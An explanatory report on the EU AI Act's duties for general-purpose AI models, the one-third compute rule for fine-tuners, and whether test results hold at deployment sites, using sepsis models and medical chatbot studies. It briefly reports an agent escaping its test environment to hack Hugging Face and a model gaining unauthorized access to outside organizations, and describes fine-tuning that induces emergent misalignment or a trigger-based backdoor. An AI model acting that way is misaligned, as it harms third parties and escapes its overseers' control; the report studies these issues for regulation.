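Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech, for example, does not count, even if its training exceeded that threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

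According to the European Commission's summary, Article 53 of the Act gives providers of general-purpose models four duties. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must give companies that build a model into their own systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

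Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to produce the two sets of documentation. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it. A licence that bans commercial use doesn't qualify for the exemption.

A provider can meet every requirement of Article 53 with a poor model. If the model often generates made-up facts, the provider has to describe this limitation but doesn't have to fix it.

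Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes with the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training starts. The provider can contest the classification by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, but not by arguing that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing a risk that still exists.

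The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Providers of open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

Under Article 55, the provider runs the evaluations. The article sets no pass mark, and no outside body has to accept the results before release. The evaluations concern risks to society at large, so they are unlikely to reveal whether the model ranks applicants for warehouse jobs fairly.

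### The Code of Practice

Independent experts completed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to give providers a detailed way to comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary.

A provider that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risk and a report on each model that poses it. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains how to submit both to the AI Office. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that the provider must allocate within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Unlike the signing official in a US agency, the people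 who hold these responsibilities don't accept the risk of any particular use of the model.

For providers that follow the Code, the Commission focuses on checking that they keep to it and may take their compliance into account when setting a fine. But the Code gives no presumption of conformity, which only harmonized standards can give. The Code is a stopgap until those standards exist.

Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Providers that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, for instance by using the Code as a benchmark for their own measures, and they can expect more requests for information.

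The Code also covers some matters that the Act barely addresses. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of malicious use of AI agents, against which the Code requires extensive precautions. They also warn that relying on codes and standards leaves providers wide discretion and could weaken the limits on agents.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

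*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days before these powers began. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that more than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency.

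The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), which relies on Euronews for these details, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

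Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. One likely difficulty is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. However, the Commission expects providers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which it counts from the start of the main training run.

A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No recall or fine appears to have followed by early December. The Commission is still settling the procedure for fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that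 period, up to a limit of ten years.

Recalling a model that runs on the developer's computers would mean switching it off, which would disable every hiring tool and hospital system that depends on it, however well their providers had assessed them. If thousands of people have already downloaded a model's parameters, nobody can get all the copies back.

### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when someone who changes a general-purpose model becomes its provider. A recital says only that people may modify or fine-tune models into new ones. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a downstream modifier (someone other than the original developer who changes a model) as the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicator is training compute, the number of operations used in training. A modifier normally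 becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For many language models, the guidelines allow a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

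Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and a law firm then fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens of legal documents, about as much text as several thousand novels.

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fallback if the original compute is unknown | about 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
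| The law firm's fine-tuning | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ |

The law firm uses 5,000 times less compute than the threshold. To become the provider, it would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens, which is far more text than any law firm has. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

The fallback applies if the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. It sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. For this model, the fallback is about 63 times lower than the ordinary threshold. A company that trained the model on 100 billion tokens would cross the fallback threshold but stay far below the ordinary one, so it could become a provider solely because the developer had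 kept its compute figures secret.

A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for the change. It adds information about the modification to the existing documentation, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. However, if the model it modifies has systemic risk, it takes on the Article 55 duties for the resulting model and must notify the Commission.

The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the developer, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. The developer's existing duties continue. When a customer uploads data and the developer's computers do the fine-tuning, it can be unclear who modified the model. The Commission decides such cases individually, and who controls the parameters may be an important factor. If the developer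 keeps that control, the customer may not be a downstream modifier.

### Whether compute is the right measure

A fixed compute threshold has practical advantages for a rule that thousands of companies must apply to themselves. A company can estimate compute before training starts from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they will run, but it can't know in advance how the model's behaviour will change. A Commission spokesperson made a similar case for the 10²³ threshold in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, calling it a fairly straightforward criterion that companies could easily check.

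A relative threshold also avoids penalizing people who work with large models. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same documents takes ten times as much compute, so people fine-tuning the larger model would reach a fixed threshold with a tenth of the data.

A compute threshold also suits some of the duties. A company that fine-tunes a model using a third of the original training compute has probably added a lot of data, so it makes sense to ask it for a copyright policy and a summary of that data. Without a threshold, a small firm that adjusts a model's tone with a few hundred of its own letters might have to publish a summary of them.

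The threshold suits the safety duties much less well. Experiments have shown that fine-tuning on very little data can weaken a model's safeguards, so the law firm's billion tokens could be more than enough to do so. Conversely, a company could use a third of the original compute to train the model further on text similar to its original training data and hardly change its behaviour.

The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". For example, in the sample calculations in its guidelines, a language model with 600 million parameters exceeds the 10²³ threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens falls below it.

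Some important changes involve no training. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, ranks the ways of customizing a model, from writing prompts to connecting it to a company's documents to fine-tuning and distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant for industrial maintenance consults an outdated manual and endangers workers. The company that connected the manual used no training compute and did not change the model's parameters.

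Distillation creates the opposite problem. The Commission does not count the larger model's training compute toward the distilled model's total, so the distilled model may have gained much of its ability from training that its total leaves out.

Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with a check of whether the modification introduces or increases a risk. Duties would grow with both the extent of the change and the likely harm. This could catch a small fine-tune that makes a model dangerous, which the one-third compute threshold alone would miss. It would also take more work, and the companies doing the checking would often know the least about the model.

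The Commission's guidelines leave some room for this approach, because the legal test they propose is whether there is a significant change, and the one-third figure is only an indicator. But in its FAQ, the Commission tells companies that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that reads this is unlikely to look for other kinds of significant change.

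It is also unclear whether repeated modifications add up. A company could retrain a model with a fifth of the original compute in March and another fifth in September. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds no answer in the guidelines and advises companies to keep a running total. The same problem arises if two companies modify the model in turn, and the second may not know what the first has done.

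### Who answers for a model below the threshold

A company that builds a chatbot on a lightly fine-tuned model is the provider of the chatbot but not of the model, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. If the chatbot isn't high-risk, the company has few duties under the Act, though it must design the chatbot so that users know they are talking to a machine.

Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for the fine-tuned model itself. Orrick infers that the original developer still is, even though someone else made the change. The Commission's reasoning gives this some support. The Commission makes those who modify a model on a large scale responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how their changes will affect systemic risk, which suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes.

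That is a fair expectation for fine-tuning in general, because the developer of a model with systemic risk knows that customers will fine-tune it and can test how easily this removes the safeguards. But the developer can't document a specific change it doesn't know about, and the Act does not require customers to report their changes. Orrick advises developers to address this by contract, for example by requiring customers to report modifications, reserving a right to audit, and restricting the kinds of fine-tuning they allow.

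Contracts help much less with open models, which anyone can download. A developer that adds extra conditions may also lose its open-source exemption, because the licence has to let people modify the model freely. The Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk, but a duty to report every modification would probably go beyond that.

Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider *only* if the model has changed significantly. Orrick sees one exception, in which a modifier becomes the provider by releasing the model under its own name. This is hard to reconcile with the guidelines. The exception could also cover more models than the rule does, because people often give fine-tuned models new names when they share them in public repositories.

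Suppose a company fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model to act as a friendly companion and accidentally makes it worse at recognizing suicidal users. Hacker and Holweg describe a similar failure in a model whose training left out psychological warning signs. The companion app is probably not high-risk, and the fine-tuning is far below the threshold. The original developer may have tested its own version thoroughly, but the AI Act does not seem to require anyone to test the version that users talk to. A company that harms its users may still be liable under other laws.

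The answer is much clearer for high-risk uses, because the provider of a high-risk system is responsible for everything in it. If the software firm in the hiring example fine-tunes a model for its tool, the conformity assessment has to cover the whole tool, including the fine-tuned model, however little compute the firm used.

The same applies to a customer that retrains a high-risk system. Suppose a retailer buys a hiring tool that contains the 70-billion-parameter model and retrains the model on 50,000 job applications of about 1,000 tokens each. The retraining takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the one-third threshold, so the retailer does not become the provider of the model. But it can still become the provider of the whole tool if the retraining counts as a substantial modification.

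These duties on high-risk systems begin only in December 2027. Until then, a hiring tool built on a fine-tuned model has much the same gap as the companion app.

A specialist that sells fine-tuned models without building any application is harder to classify. If its fine-tuning stays below the threshold, it is not the provider of a general-purpose model, and it has no AI system to certify. A software firm that puts the specialist's model into a high-risk tool must certify the tool. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information the software firm needs, but Article 53 does not require the specialist to document its training.

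### Where the model ends and the system begins

The one-third rule applies only to changes to the model, so companies need to know which parts of an application belong to the model. If the model consists of its architecture and trained parameters, as Sun and colleagues propose, a new prompt or document collection changes only the system. The system's provider would therefore be responsible for the outdated maintenance manual.

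Adapters are harder to classify. Many companies fine-tune a model by leaving its original parameters unchanged and training a small additional set, called an adapter, which they can load or remove. An adapter seems to belong to the model because it consists of trained parameters. But a company can store it in a separate file and sell it to people who already have the model, which makes it look more like an added component. Sun and colleagues include adapters among the parts of a language model that their definitions need to classify.

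The European Commission defines a model more broadly, treating everything the developer does after the main training run as part of the same model, because developers compress, merge and distil their models in ways that make versions hard to tell apart. Whether a change creates a new model can therefore depend on who makes it. If a developer retrains its model with half the original compute, the result is legally the same model, but if a customer does so, the result is normally a new one. This is a reasonable way to allocate duties, since the developer is responsible either way, but it is less helpful to a software firm that wants to know whether last year's test results apply to the version it is renting now.

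Companies can also use the boundary to their advantage. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition service from up to three billion images. When regulators objected that the service violated privacy, the company replied that its algorithm was a neutral model because it was technically separate from the database of facial data. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute these outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is weak evidence that the argument works in court.

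AI agents make the boundary harder to maintain. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act rests on the assumption that people can define the limits of a model or system when they put it into use, and that its risks then stay fairly stable. Suppose the law firm first uses its fine-tuned model only to draft letters, and later connects it to the office email. No parameter has changed, so the one-third rule is irrelevant, and the firm still isn't using the model for anything on the high-risk list. But a mistake can now send a client's file to the opposing party, where before it would have produced a bad draft.

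## Whether test results on a model hold where it is used

A model can perform better at some sites than at others, so a hospital has reason to run its own tests rather than rely only on the vendor's. Studies of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have found large differences in performance between hospitals, though at least one product stayed accurate at new sites. A chatbot's usefulness also depends on who is using it, and a company that fine-tunes a model for one task can change its behaviour far outside that task.

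### Epic's sepsis model at one hospital

Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each patient a risk score and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had evaluated it adequately.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports how University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

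A common measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

The model raised alerts on 18% of stays and still missed 67% of patients with sepsis (1,709 people). Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of the patients with sepsis it caught, and it identified only 183 who had not received them.

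Part of the gap came from differences in how Epic and the Michigan team measured the model's performance. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way can get credit for flagging sepsis that a doctor has already noticed. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

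The drop to 0.63 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of moving the model to a new hospital. To isolate that effect, researchers have to apply the same definition of sepsis at several sites.

### The same model at several sites

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's sepsis prediction models on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUC of Epic's first model ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a wider range, from 0.47 to 0.83, in earlier outside tests, but those tests may not all have defined sepsis the same way.

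In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the first version. All four systems in the study retrained the second version before switching it on, and it performed better than the first version at every site. Its AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 roughly matched or exceeded the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

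To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold | Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
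| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

To catch the same share of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed one of 37. Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold, and nobody could have predicted this from Epic's published AUC.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the hospital had a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. With them included, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Much of that difference depends on how quickly each hospital draws and analyses blood, which Epic could not have tested in advance.

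The study can't show how the new version performs without local retraining. The alerts were live, so they may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

Some models remain accurate at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, at four emergency departments of another health system. Across 205,005 visits, its AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. Duke researchers led this study of their own institution's model, and all four departments belonged to one organization. It took a full study to establish that accuracy held at these sites, but the result still weakens the claim that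 every new site needs one.

### How rarity changes the value of an alert

MetroHealth had the highest AUC in the table, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon. Sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so the model had fewer cases to find and more patients who could set off a false alarm.

A simple example separates this effect from the others. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it catches 80% of people who have an illness, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of people who don't. The vendor tested it where 10% of patients had the illness. The hospital that buys it has a prevalence of only 2%. The share of alerts that are correct is:

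(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

| Per 10,000 patients | Vendor's test site | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the illness | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 800 | 160 |
| False alerts | 900 | 980 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |

The tool still tells ill people from healthy ones just as well as it did before. But nearly half of its alerts at the vendor's test site would be real cases, compared with one in seven at the new hospital, so nurses at the new hospital are more likely to start ignoring them.

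A hospital can do this calculation before buying a model if the vendor discloses the model's sensitivity and specificity and the hospital knows how common the illness is among its own patients. The result is only a first estimate, because sensitivity and specificity also change between sites. In the sepsis study, the false-alarm rate at the same sensitivity ranged from 4% to 17%.

### Members of the public using a chatbot

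In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

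The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants using the models named a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone identified the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

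Some of the loss came from people leaving out information the model needed, which happened in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. When a model mentioned the right condition, it often mentioned wrong ones too, and participants were poor at choosing between them.

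Testing the models on exam questions or with simulated patients would not have revealed how poorly people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario's conditions while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario itself. Simulated patients, played by another language model, named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, but their results on particular scenarios bore no relation to those of real people.

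The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that lists five conditions has more chances to be right than the participants, who named only 1.33 on average.

In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of an agent built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, mostly through follow-up questions, and were on average about 28% more accurate. Doctors also read 517 of the conversations, all with users who had reported a clinician's diagnosis, and the agent's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'.

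This suggests that a developer can fix part of the problem before release by making the system ask better questions. But Breda and colleagues measured the agent's conclusions, whereas Bean and colleagues measured the person's, and in the British study many of the model's correct answers did not make it into the person's conclusion. The Google study also relied on users' self-reported diagnoses, and the doctors in the comparison couldn't ask their own questions.

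Researchers disagree about how to test newer products. OpenAI launched a consumer health service in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the service recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, based on 960 responses to scenarios written by clinicians. Other researchers repeated part of the test on five consumer models and could not consistently reproduce that rate. They argued that the original test used an exam-style format very unlike how consumers write. If they are right, the first test is weak evidence of how the service performs for real users, but a better score on more natural prompts still wouldn't show what people do with the advice.

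The problem persists in newer models. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 was the best of three models at answering patients' questions about breathing problems, but that all three underestimated the urgency of some cases. The paper limits its findings to the prompts, settings and interfaces tested.

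A larger trial with human users has finished, but its results do not appear to have been published by early December 2026. According to its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compared AI assistance with ordinary internet search in 6,360 participants between April and July 2025.

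### Fine-tuning that changes more than its task

A test result can also stop applying when someone changes the model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code containing security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, which the original model almost never did. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on flawed code that the user had requested for a security class. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50% for some models.

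Few companies would deliberately train a model on flawed code, but ordinary data can weaken safeguards too. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on a standard set of everyday instructions. The model then gave harmful answers to about 16% of dangerous requests, up from 0.3%. That model is now old, and the size of the effect depends on how the training is done. Fine-tuning on this scale is far below the European Commission's one-third threshold.

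Hacker and Holweg propose dividing testing along the same lines as certification and authorization. The developer would test the base model with general benchmarks, and the company that customizes it would test the adapted version in its own setting, with measures suited to that setting. If the developer keeps a copy of the base model, it can run the same prompts through both versions to see whether a fault predates the customization.

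The fine-tuning experiments expose a weakness in this plan. A company that fine-tunes a coding assistant and then tests it only on coding would miss hostile answers to other questions, so it would also need to repeat some of the developer's general safety tests. Even those tests can miss the problem. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. But the damage may be fairly easy to repair once it is found. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way.

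Retraining can also change who gets a wrong decision while leaving the overall accuracy the same. Suppose the old and new versions of a hiring tool each make 100 mistakes on the same 1,000 applicants, so both are 90% accurate. If the mistakes fall on entirely different people, the two versions disagree about 200 applicants, and an employer that compares only the accuracy figures will not notice.

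In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose that providers train several equally accurate versions of a model and tell deployers in which cases the versions' outputs differ. An employer using a hiring model could then have a recruiter decide those cases. Versions that give the same output can still all be wrong, particularly if they were trained on the same biased data. The employer also depends on the provider for this check, since it usually can't retrain the model itself.

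### What a local check can find

A hospital can check a tool locally with a silent trial, in which the tool runs on real cases but staff don't see its output. After a few weeks, the hospital compares the tool's alerts with what happened to the patients. This can reveal a badly set threshold, a missing feed of laboratory results or too many false alarms. A silent trial is easiest before staff start using the tool. Wong and colleagues could not run both sepsis models silently because the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

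A silent trial doesn't show how staff react to the alerts. To learn that, the hospital has to watch people use the tool, as researchers did in the chatbot trial.

False alarms are fairly easy to count because someone can follow up each alert, but missed cases are much harder to find. In the earlier example with a prevalence of 2%, the tool raises no alert for 8,860 of every 10,000 patients, and 40 of those patients are ill. If the hospital reviewed 500 of their records at random, it would find about two missed cases.

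To estimate sensitivity, the hospital therefore needs enough patients who really have the illness. A standard approximation for 95% confidence is:

cases needed ≈ 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin of error²

For a tool with an expected sensitivity of 80%, this gives:

| Margin of error | Patients with the illness | All patients, at 10% prevalence | All patients, at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
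| ±10 points | 62 | 620 | 3,100 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 12,300 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 6,830 | 34,150 |

If a hospital sees 10,000 patients a year and 2% of them have the condition, it sees 200 cases a year. It would need nearly four months of data for a margin of error of ten percentage points and about 15 months for a margin of five, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model. Checking four age groups separately would take about 250 cases even with the ten-point margin.

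Checking a small number of cases can expose a tool that misses two-thirds of them, as Epic's first model did at Michigan, but it can't distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one. If a tool with an advertised sensitivity of 80% catches only 7 of the first 20 cases, the hospital can be confident that something is wrong. If it catches 16 of 20, the true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

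The hospital can save time by running the tool on the old records of patients it already knows had sepsis, instead of searching through thousands of healthy patients. But this leaves out patients whose sepsis the doctors never recognized, and the tool is supposed to help with exactly those patients.

Local checks can easily miss rare harms. If a hospital reads 300 chatbot conversations and finds no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At 50,000 conversations a year, that is up to about 500 dangerous answers. Developers can run many more test prompts, so they are better placed to look for rare failures that don't depend on local conditions.

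An employer that uses a hiring tool never learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. It can still compare scores between groups, or ask recruiters to rank a sample of applications without seeing the tool's ranking. But if the rankings match, that may be because the recruiters and the tool have the same bias.

### How many hospitals run their own tests

Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. In the survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their records software supplier. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to run local tests.

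The hospitals reported on themselves, and a "yes" could probably mean anything from a year-long study to a brief look at a dashboard. Even so, about two in five hospitals using these models reported no local test of accuracy. This is consistent with the low share of English hospital software that has both required safety cases.

More money and skilled staff would help, but a small hospital may still have too few patients to measure a tool's accuracy precisely. A rural hospital with 30 sepsis cases a year would need about two years to estimate a tool's sensitivity to within ten percentage points. The deployer's monitoring duty in the EU AI Act doesn't shorten that time. The hospital could pool its cases with those of similar hospitals, but a good average can hide one site where the tool fails. On its own, it can still work out the expected share of false alarms, check that laboratory data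 reach the tool in time, and notice within a year if the tool misses most sepsis cases.

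## Information, supervision and liability across the chain

A hospital with 30 sepsis cases a year can't measure a tool's accuracy precisely, so it depends on what the vendor tells it. The vendor depends on the developer of the model inside the tool. The AI Act requires some information to pass down this chain and less to pass up it. If the tool injures someone, missing information can make a claim harder to prove.

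### What the model's developer discloses

Annex XII lists the minimum that the developer of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it. The software firm in the hiring example would learn which tasks the model is meant for, what the acceptable-use policy and licence allow, how many parameters the model has, how long its inputs can be, and how to connect it to other software. The firm would also learn what type of data the developer used, where it came from and how the developer selected it.

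Article 53 requires this documentation to give the firm a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, but Annex XII doesn't list test results among its contents. Punzi and colleagues point out that Annex XII is a strict subset of Annex XI, the fuller file that only the authorities can see. The fuller file explains the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices, and a company would need some of this information to certify a hiring system. The Code of Practice provides a standard form for the documentation but adds little to what customers receive.

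A firm that rents a closed model can learn more about it by changing one part of a CV and seeing how the score changes. It can remove a career break, for example, or change the applicant's background while keeping the qualifications the same. These tests may show that the model penalizes career breaks, but the firm can't infer from them whether the next version will do the same.

### What the deployer learns

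Article 13 requires the software firm's instructions to the employer to cover the tool's purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also cover the input data the tool expects, any changes to the tool that the firm planned in its conformity assessment, the human oversight measures, and the maintenance and updates the tool needs. Finally, they must help the employer interpret the output and the logs.

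A vendor can supply most of this and still leave out something recruiters need to know. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) examines a recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to use. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores each answer separately and ranks candidates by weighted total. Recruiters could see every question, answer and score, but not whether software or an outsourced human assessor had produced each score.

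Whether software or a human assessor did the scoring matters because the software scores each answer out of context, while an assessor reads the whole interview and can pick up clues about the candidate's background. The vendor's tests found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in its most used scoring models, but its testing and risk management didn't fully cover the human assessors. The system already recorded who had done the scoring, so the vendor only had to display that information.

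The vendor described the tool as support for recruiters, who would make the decisions themselves. But recruiters could not edit a score, so disagreeing with the ranking took much more work than accepting it. Brännström and colleagues warn that responsibility for such leftover risks may shift to the organization that uses the tool.

### The written agreement with suppliers

Where these documents fall short, the Act relies on contracts. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies something used in it must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Since the July 2026 amendments, the article has expressly covered AI models. It exempts free and open-source tools and components, but not open-source general-purpose models. A software firm that downloads an open model for its hiring tool therefore seems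 to need a written agreement with the model's developer, even though the two may have had no contact.

The amendments also introduced fines for breaches. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed on the fines, which became law in July. The maximum fine is generally 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply to "providers and operators", which should include model developers but perhaps not companies that supply only data, because the Act's definition of an operator doesn't mention such companies.

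It is unclear how far up the chain the duty reaches. The hiring firm might build on an assistant whose vendor rents a model from a developer through a cloud platform. CERRE (2025) finds that the Act barely covers such platforms, although they could be crucial for monitoring risks and sharing information. Read literally, Article 25(4) applies to every company whose product ends up in the high-risk system, even if it has never dealt with the hiring firm.

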